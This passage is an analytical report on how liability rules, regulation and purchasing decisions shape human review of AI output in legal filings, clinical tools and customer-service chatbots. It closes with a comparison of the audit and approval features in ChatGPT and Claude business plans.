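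People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%. They have no professional licence to lose and are unlikely to buy a research subscription for one lawsuit. They may also struggle with the fourth step, because it takes some legal training to tell what a decision established.

Demand from large firms may lead to better verification features that don't help most of the people who file fake citations. Large firms can usually afford Westlaw or Lexis, while the lawyers in *Mata* turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription was too limited. Free lookup tools reduce that gap, but only for people who know they need to check citations.

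Courts could run a citation lookup on every brief when it is filed. If the lookup failed to find a citation, the system could prompt the filer to correct or explain it before a judge or opponent spent time on it. This would catch invented cases regardless of which tools filers had bought, but someone would still have to read the real cases to find any that were misused.

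## Clinical AI tools, physician liability and hospital purchasing

Doctors, like lawyers, are personally responsible for work they sign, but no opposing side checks a medical note for mistakes before it affects a patient. Doctors already sign notes and prescriptions, so a hospital rarely needs to buy an approval step from an AI vendor. It may still want help checking the AI's work and a record of what the AI did.

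### Signatures, sources and logs in three products

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor edits and signs. In some products, such as Abridge's, the doctor can select a passage and see the part of the conversation it came from. If the draft says the patient has no chest pain, the doctor can check whether the patient said "not today".

Other tools draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor or nurse edits the draft or writes a new reply, then sends it. Clinics in California have an extra reason to keep that step, because since January 2025 they have had to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

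When an AI tool advises on diagnosis or treatment, the doctor signs the prescription, order or report that follows, but not the advice itself. The patient's record may therefore show what the doctor did without showing what the AI recommended.

| Product | Where the clinician signs | What a source link can show | What the log may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | On the finished note | The part of the conversation behind a sentence | The AI's first draft and the recording |
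| Replies to patients | By pressing Send | The message or record entry behind a statement | The unedited draft |
| Diagnostic advice | On the order, prescription or report | The patient data, guideline or study behind the advice | The advice, and why the doctor rejected it |

US privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, so a hospital can usually find out who signed a note and when. Whether it can recover the AI's draft depends on the product and its settings.

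### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its vendor may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption, which has four conditions:

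- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

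The last condition gives vendors a reason to build verification features. Suppose FDA clearance would cost a vendor $400,000 and delay by six months the launch of a product that earns $100,000 a month in profit. If the vendor could qualify for the exemption by spending $200,000 on source links and explanations, it would come out $800,000 ahead, even if no hospital paid extra for those features.

To meet this condition, FDA (2026) recommends that vendors identify the data the software uses, explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and show the doctor what is missing from the patient's data. Two of FDA's example tools, one for cancer and one for depression, rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool does neither,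 so it is a device.

FDA bases the exemption on what the software is meant to enable, not on an audit trail or evidence that doctors open the links, although it says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. A vendor could therefore qualify with well-designed links that doctors ignore. But advertising the tool as a way to skip review would be risky, because it would suggest that the vendor wants doctors to rely on the tool.

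Source links cannot exempt software that reads scans from FDA oversight. They also cannot exempt a sepsis alarm, because the doctor has too little time to check the alarm, and FDA notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations. For these tools, the law relies more on FDA's oversight of the product than on the doctor's ability to check the advice.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the agency to make such changes without first asking for public comment. The revision lets more products reach the market without FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026).

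Under FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, a tool that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. For example, a tool can now recommend a single antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In several similar examples, FDA adds that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output.

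The change gives more vendors an incentive to add source links. In 2022 the maker of a single-answer tool gained little from adding them, since the tool would be regulated as a device anyway. Now the links can help it avoid the device rules. However, a doctor who sees one answer has no alternatives to compare it with, so the revision could lead to less checking even as more tools include source links.

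FDA's treatment of urgent decisions has barely changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but did not say how urgent a decision has to be for the limit to apply. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can fall outside the device rules, while one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours cannot, and vendors with tools between these two cases have to guess whether the rules apply.

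### Generative AI and the question of who answers for it

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper does not change policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), but two of its ideas could affect review features.

FDA suggests asking for more evidence about tools that act by themselves than about tools that act under a clinician's supervision, so a clinician approval step could reduce the testing a vendor has to do. FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs. Vendors would need to keep good logs of outputs for this review. These ideas may not matter for AI scribes, which Innolitics thinks are "possibly not"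 medical devices.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. If vendors bore more of the loss, they would have more reason to build in checks, and hospitals would have less reason to pay for them. But FDA does not decide malpractice suits, which fall mainly under state law.

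### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor's legal risk depends partly on how a jury would view the decision to accept or reject the AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

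In the story, a patient with ovarian cancer gets worse after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one version, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
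|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the average reasonableness rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the doctor's decision, whichever dose the doctor gave, and about 0.3 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. Giving a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice was rated lowest. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice were statistically equivalent in all three groups, so a doctor facing unusual advice had no clear legal reason to prefer either. Every average was above the scale's midpoint of four, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

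AI may increase radiologists' legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in one patient's brain and an abnormality in another's chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the vendor AZmed. That figure appears to be for one of the two cases. One of the researchers warned that missing something an AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

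In a follow-up study, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026)). Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The second reading therefore helped the radiologist's defence, although it didn't prevent the mistake.

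A hospital could estimate what that protection is worth. If one scan in 50,000 leads to such a lawsuit and losing costs $1 million, cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points would save an average of $220,000 per lawsuit, or $4.40 per scan. A 30-second second look by a radiologist paid $300 an hour would cost $2.50, so the hospital would save money even if the second look never caught an error.

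### The shortage of real claims

Tacconelli and colleagues say they rely on simulations because there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI, so there is little real evidence to compare with these results. Their experiment describes only one cancer case, in a written story without the competing experts and deliberation of a trial. Most US malpractice claims end without a jury verdict, so jurors' attitudes matter mainly through what lawyers and insurers expect juries to do when they settle.

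The experiments also assume that a patient has already been injured, but a hospital's total risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on how a jury would react. If rejecting bad advice prevents enough injuries, doctors should reject it even though jurors judge them more harshly when a patient is harmed.

Doctors worry about liability even without many lawsuits. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, one doctor asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected the doctor to remain at fault because the doctor is supposed to oversee the AI. Such fears can create demand for review features long before any court has ruled.

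### More records or fewer

A hospital's lawyer could use the mock-jury results to argue for better records. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's warning, a note explaining why shows that they considered it. Records of the AI's past mistakes would also help, because jurors judged radiologists less severely when they knew its error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* If 90 of the AI's last 100 warnings were false alarms, dismissing the next one looks more reasonable. To show this, the hospital needs a log that links each warning to the eventual diagnosis.

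The same results could persuade another hospital to keep fewer of the software's warnings. Jurors were harshest when they saw a stored warning that the radiologist had overruled, and a hospital that never saved it would have less to explain. The hospital could set the software to discard warnings once the radiologist signs the report, though it could not lawfully delete them after it expected a lawsuit. It would also lose evidence that might have defended its doctors, and it could not learn from cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed.

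Doctors might instead accept the AI's advice more often to protect themselves. They would still sign off on decisions, but with less independent judgement. Experiments on detection have found that clinicians sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little.

In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the follow-up study, calls such findings "vital" for hospitals deciding whether to buy an AI product or require a particular workflow. Nobody seems to have shown that a hospital has changed a purchasing decision because of these findings.

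### What hospitals ask for when they buy

Guidance for hospitals emphasizes evidence and monitoring more than approval steps. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety incidents, and assessment of risk and bias, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* reports that the guidance also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring.

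Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients. A tool that worked well at a university hospital in Boston might do worse at a rural hospital with older patients and different scanners. To run the test, the hospital needs access to the tool's outputs and a record of what later happened to each patient.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not certify individual products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so a vendor cannot earn it by adding a feature. But CHAI's accompanying playbooks cover oversight of outside vendors, which gives a hospital seeking certification a reason to ask vendors for testing data and logs.

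Purchasing criteria for particular specialties have a similar emphasis. The ECLAIR guidelines, which a group of European radiologists published in 2021, tell buyers to consider a product's relevance, performance and validation, usability, legal status, and cost and support, but have no separate heading for human review.

Hospitals don't always do the checks that such guidance recommends. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The figures predate most generative AI tools in hospitals and both pieces of Joint Commission work, but they suggest that many hospitals will use a tool without the evidence they would need to defend it.

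### When good evidence reduces human review

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows why a hospital might pay for AI to reduce human review. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

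| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found between screenings was not. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was no worse on the second measure, and it did.

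The AI sent about 90% of mammograms to a single radiologist, and interim results showed 44.3% less reading work, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That reduction is close to what the 90% figure implies. If two radiologists read every mammogram, 100 women would need 200 readings. With one reading for 90 women and two for the other ten, they would need 110, or 45% fewer. If each reading costs $10, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would save $900,000, which it could spend on the AI.

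The saving could disappear if the AI led radiologists to call back many more women for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more work than replacing one of the two readers would save. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the Swedish trial's interim results, the recall rate was only slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%).

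AI is already in use in some US clinics, in Hungary and in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In Denmark, radiologists' reading workload fell by about a third, and they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

These programmes bought the AI because they had evidence that a second human reading was usually unnecessary, not because it made checking easier. That evidence covered the whole process, including the radiologists. An advisory tool that avoids FDA review by showing its sources may reach hospitals with much less evidence of this kind, so its buyers have more reason to keep checking its output.

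The trial does not support removing the last human reader, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. This limits how far its results apply to American hospitals, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Without a routine second reading to drop, these hospitals could save the same amount of work only by leaving many mammograms to the AI alone.

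## Customer-service chatbots, liability rulings and the return of human staff

A chatbot's reply usually reaches the customer without an employee reading it first. If the reply is wrong, the company may have to pay for the mistake, but no professional's licence is at risk. Customer service is therefore a test of whether ordinary liability, without professional accountability, leads companies to put people back into the process.

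### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of booking the first, but Air Canada refused the discount.

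Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

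Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for this argument, but the wording is the tribunal's. The tribunal reasoned that a chatbot is part of the website, and that customers have no reason to double-check one part of a website against another.

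Air Canada also weakened its defence by telling the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and by relying on contract terms that it never submitted. A company that could show that it regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care. Test records and audit trails can therefore be worth keeping as evidence against a negligence claim, even when nobody approves individual replies.

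The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

The closest later case came from Germany. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known from social media, had a chatbot that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot described both doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither has. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer organisation, sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026.

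Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source material contained no false claims about the doctors, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control, citing as proof how easily the company had corrected it after the complaint. The law firm Härting summarises the ruling as treating the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

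On that reasoning, Aesthetify would have lost even with careful testing, because the consumer group did not have to prove negligence to obtain an order against the false claims. The court added that the company would also have lost under a duty-of-care test, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In January 2026, by contrast, a Chinese court ruled for the developer of an AI tool. A man surnamed Liang had asked the tool about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. According to Sixth Tone, it then promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The law firm Gowling WLG says Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault. It says they are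 strict about illegal content but more pragmatic about accuracy.

The Hangzhou court agreed with the Canadian tribunal that an AI is not a legal person, but this helped the claimant in one case and the company in the other. Air Canada could not shift responsibility to its chatbot, while Liang could not hold the developer to a promise that only the AI had made. The rulings are compatible because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while Liang's AI was answering a general question about a university the developer did not run. However, a company can also be liable for its AI's statements about others. ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that a German court held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries.

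DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

US courts could also borrow from the law on employees who exceed their authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an unauthorised discount code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a court would ask whether the shop had led customers to believe its chatbot could offer discounts, regardless of what the owner intended.

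### Whether small awards change the design

Awards the size of Moffatt's are too small to justify having a person approve every reply. If approval takes three minutes per conversation and staff cost C$30 an hour, it costs C$1.50 per conversation and would have to prevent one C$812 award in about every 540 conversations to break even. An airline with a million chatbot conversations a year would have to prevent about 1,850 successful claims. Most customers who lose a few hundred dollars never sue, which makes approval even harder to justify.

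Correcting a known error is much cheaper, and companies do it without waiting for a ruling. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt in February 2023, a year before the ruling, that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the consumer group's warning letter. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally and added a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist.

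Liability is likely to produce design changes like this filter, which costs almost nothing per conversation and involves no human reviewer. The filter is also crude, because Aesthetify has employed doctors who do hold specialist titles, and its chatbot presumably can no longer mention them.

Under the Hamm ruling, Aesthetify had to pay €260 for the warning letter plus the costs of the lawsuit, but each culpable repetition of the false claim could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Such an order gives a company good reason to test its chatbot on the banned statement, but no similar reason to check its answers about prices or opening hours.

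Publicity from a case may hurt a company more than the damages. In National's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?*, technology lawyer Barry Sookman asks whether Air Canada would have done better to settle, though he acknowledges that it may have tried.

Publicity seems to have helped persuade BMW Toronto to honour its chatbot's offer to buy back a customer's car for the balance of the customer's loan. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, describes the offer as a costly error, though no court forced the dealer to pay. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that the dealership did so after media scrutiny and now leaves such transactions to people.

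That restriction makes economic sense. If an employee takes five minutes to handle an offer, at a cost of C$2.50, and a bad offer costs C$5,000, human handling pays for itself if it prevents one bad offer in 2,000. Offers to buy cars are also rare compared with routine questions, so the total cost of having employees handle them is small.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of AI replacing service staff. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in the first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

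In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for remote customer-service work, and Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want".

Klarna had decided to offer a person to customers who wanted one, which many people took as a retreat from AI. But it kept expanding the assistant, and AI handled more of the work overall. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

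In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and said it "should have been more thorough in our assessment of the roles required".

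The four companies changed course for different reasons:

| Company | Apparent reason for the change | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Poor quality and customer preference | Offered a person to customers who ask |
| Commonwealth Bank | Labour dispute and a wrong forecast of workload | Kept the staff who answer calls |
| BMW Toronto | A costly offer and bad publicity | Had people handle such deals |
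| Aesthetify | Legal threat | Added an instruction and a filter |

Of these pressures, only the legal threat did not lead companies to add or keep human staff. In response to the others, companies added or kept staff to deal with customers directly, not to approve the chatbot's replies. Four companies that made the news are a poor sample, and firms that quietly added approval steps would not appear in it.

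Labour law can also protect human reviewers without requiring companies to keep human review. Fortune (2026) describes a Chinese technology worker, surnamed Zhou, whose job was to check the accuracy of language models' output. When an AI took over the job, the company demoted Zhou with a 40% pay cut, then dismissed Zhou for refusing the new role. The courts supported compensation, which makes replacing a human reviewer more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

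### What customers and service managers told Gartner

Klarna's promise matches what customers say they want. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said companies that use generative AI for customer service must provide a way to reach a person. Half said generative AI made their interactions easier. Those unwilling to use it most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds.

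Like the surveys of business buyers, this one doesn't show how many customers would wait longer, pay more or change supplier to get a human. The answer about switching from the AI to a human is more useful to a company, because it suggests that some reluctant customers might try the AI first if a human were available. The company might then need fewer staff, even though it promises everyone access to a human.

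Managers are cutting customer-service jobs more slowly than headlines suggest. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in September and October 2025. Of these, 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs up to the first quarter of 2027, while 63% were shrinking their frontline teams gradually by not replacing people who left, and 85% were giving agents new tasks. Customers could still end up with fewer people to reach, since attrition can shrink a team as much as layoffs do.

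Gartner (2026) forecast in February that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would by 2027 rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Only 20% of leaders in its October 2025 survey had reduced staffing because of AI. If the forecast held for that sample, about 32 of the 321 organisations would rehire.

The forecast has not yet had a proper test. Gartner's April figures cannot test it because they come from the same period as the survey behind the forecast. The famous reversals do not help much either. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts, so it had nobody to rehire. Klarna did recruit people again, but its AI took on more work at the same time. A fair test would require tracking the companies that made cuts and counting the staff who do similar work, whatever their titles. Even if half of those companies rehired, the reason could be customer growth rather than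 a failure of the AI.

### Laws that give customers a right to a person

California's AB 1609 will require large companies to give customers access to human agents, which Klarna already does by choice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, apart from certain utilities. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), their websites must let customers request a human agent during business hours. The company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot.

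The first version of the bill was stricter and would have required a live representative within five minutes, according to a January announcement from the office of its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee names a union, Communications Workers of America District 9, as the sponsor, so the bill may partly reflect concern about jobs as well as customers' frustration.

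Business groups opposed even the weaker version. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned of significant costs, higher prices and possibly worse service. If a covered company received 100,000 requests for a person each year, and each took ten minutes at $30 an hour, the cost would be $500,000, or at most 0.1% of its revenue. The burden would be much heavier for a retailer with thin margins and millions of requests.

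PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives it as $10,000. Either amount would pay for at least 1,000 of those ten-minute conversations.

Other laws cover particular industries. California requires food-delivery platforms to promptly connect customers to a person if automation cannot solve their problem, according to CX Dive. A European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers ask for a person before they sign a contract if the firm uses a chatbot or similar tool. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026.

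### A person to reach or a person who approves

The right to reach a person helps only customers who know they need one. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the same day as the chatbot conversation and learned the approximate discounted fare. The tribunal saw no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claims after travel, and Moffatt, who believed the chatbot, had no reason to ask about that rule. Having a person approve the chatbot's reply might have caught the error before Moffatt saw it, but only if the reviewer knew the policy and read the reply carefully.

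California's new laws treat access to a human and human review separately. AB 1609 lets customers leave the chatbot for a person but doesn't require anyone to check the chatbot's answers. SB 947, which the governor signed in the same session, bars employers from using automated systems to discipline or fire workers without human review. Legislators evidently think losing a job is serious enough to justify a check on every decision, unlike getting a wrong answer about a refund.

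AB 1609 creates demand for vendors to offer handoffs, which transfer a conversation from the AI to a person. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building them into their AI service products. A handoff can also serve as a review feature if the employee receives the transcript, which provides an audit trail and lets the employee correct an earlier mistake that the customer hasn't noticed. A transfer alone is not a review feature, because the employee may not know what the AI said.

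PYMNTS also reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes handoffs cheaper for buyers, who no longer pay for both the AI and the employee, but it gives Zendesk a financial reason to limit them. Zendesk can do that by making the AI better at solving problems or by making human staff harder to reach. A buyer could detect the latter by tracking how many customers ask for a person and how many get one.

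Many customers now avoid company chatbots. Gartner found that in their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. If an outside tool invents a refund policy, the company has not made the false statement, and *Moffatt* is of little help to a customer with a claim against the company. The company also has no transcript to check, and its staff may hear about the error only when the customer calls to claim the refund.

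## Who gets review features under each product plan

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a refund, a lease or a rash has no compliance department and gets only the review features the vendor includes in a personal plan. If businesses pay for these features and vendors then offer them to everyone, business demand could protect many people who had no part in buying them.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Codex in December 2026

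The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic offered in early December 2026, except for the entries for ChatGPT's free plan, which come from a mid-2026 price list. "Not listed" means the vendor's description of the plan doesn't mention the feature.

| Plan or product | Audit logs | Export for compliance staff | Administrator control of permissions | Retention settings | Source links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
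| ChatGPT Free | No | No | No, the user decides | Not listed | In web search |
| ChatGPT Business | Not listed | No | For the whole workspace | Not listed | In web search |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Also by role | Yes | In web search |
| Claude Team | No | No | Not listed | No custom settings | In web search |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In web search |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Users can export their own | With ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | With ChatGPT Enterprise, also by group | Up to whoever stores the exported logs | Not applicable |

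Everyone gets source links, but only the plans for large organisations include records for compliance staff. When ChatGPT uses a connected app such as Gmail, it can ask for approval before every action, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions itself. Some apps also allow a setting with no prompts. Personal accounts can have these approval settings too, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, but in a company workspace the administrator can set the level for everyone.

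A person with an eligible personal account may be able to click "Always allow" to stop all future prompts for an app's supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of a managed workspace, so employees still see some approval prompts that they could turn off on a personal account.

Default settings also differ between business plans. New apps generally start switched off in ChatGPT Enterprise and switched on in ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Large organisations therefore get time to examine an app before staff can use it, much as they got extra time before Claude Code's default changed. A ten-person company on the Business plan has to find the setting and turn the app off if it wants to examine the app first.

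### What a small firm pays for records

ChatGPT's compliance export gives Enterprise and Edu customers logs that nobody can edit, which they can feed into software for security monitoring or for finding evidence in lawsuits. But the logs are available for only 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. A company that needs six months of logs, as the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, must download them regularly and store them itself.

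Claude's audit logs, compliance export and custom retention settings likewise come only with Enterprise, which has a minimum of 20 seats, or 50 if bought through the sales team, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts both a standard Team seat and a self-service Enterprise seat at $20 a month with annual billing. But the Team price includes some usage, while Enterprise customers pay separately for all usage.

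A law firm with five users would pay $100 a month for Team. To get audit logs, it would have to buy 20 Enterprise seats for $400 a month, leave 15 unused, and pay for usage on top. For a firm with 20 users, the seats cost $400 on either plan, so getting the logs adds only the cost of the usage that Team would have included. The smallest firms therefore pay the most per person for audit logs, although they may need them just as much if a client sues.

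Technically skilled users have a cheaper option. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setting that exports a log of the user's prompts, each approval decision and the result of each action. A developer can turn it on by adding a few lines to a configuration file. The log is a fairly good audit trail, but someone who doesn't write software is unlikely to set it up, and a developer who controls the file can also switch the log off. Employers that want dependable records therefore still have a reason to pay for central records.

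### Which features spread beyond business plans

Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest example of a feature that began in a business plan. It reached the Team plan about two months before the individual Pro plan, though it is less clear that business demand was the cause. At least one company, Nuro, wanted such a tool badly enough to try building its own, but Anthropic may have started with Team customers to test auto mode on a smaller group. Auto mode also replaces most human approval, so it protects users without helping them judge the agent's work.

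OpenAI seems to consider approval steps part of the product for individual as well as business customers. On 9 July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that lets users approve important actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, its release notes at an Indonesian-language address, users of the individual Pro plan received the agent in the first group, along with Enterprise and Edu users and before Business users.

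Some administrative features have become available to smaller companies. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* from early 2026 shows no analytics dashboard in the Business plan, but by late November OpenAI listed usage analytics and spending controls for that plan. If the copy is accurate, small companies gained a better view of how much their staff use ChatGPT, but not a record of what the AI did.

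OpenAI launched the compliance export for Enterprise customers in July 2024 and has since extended it to Edu workspaces, but not to Business or personal accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use to the export, according to its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*.

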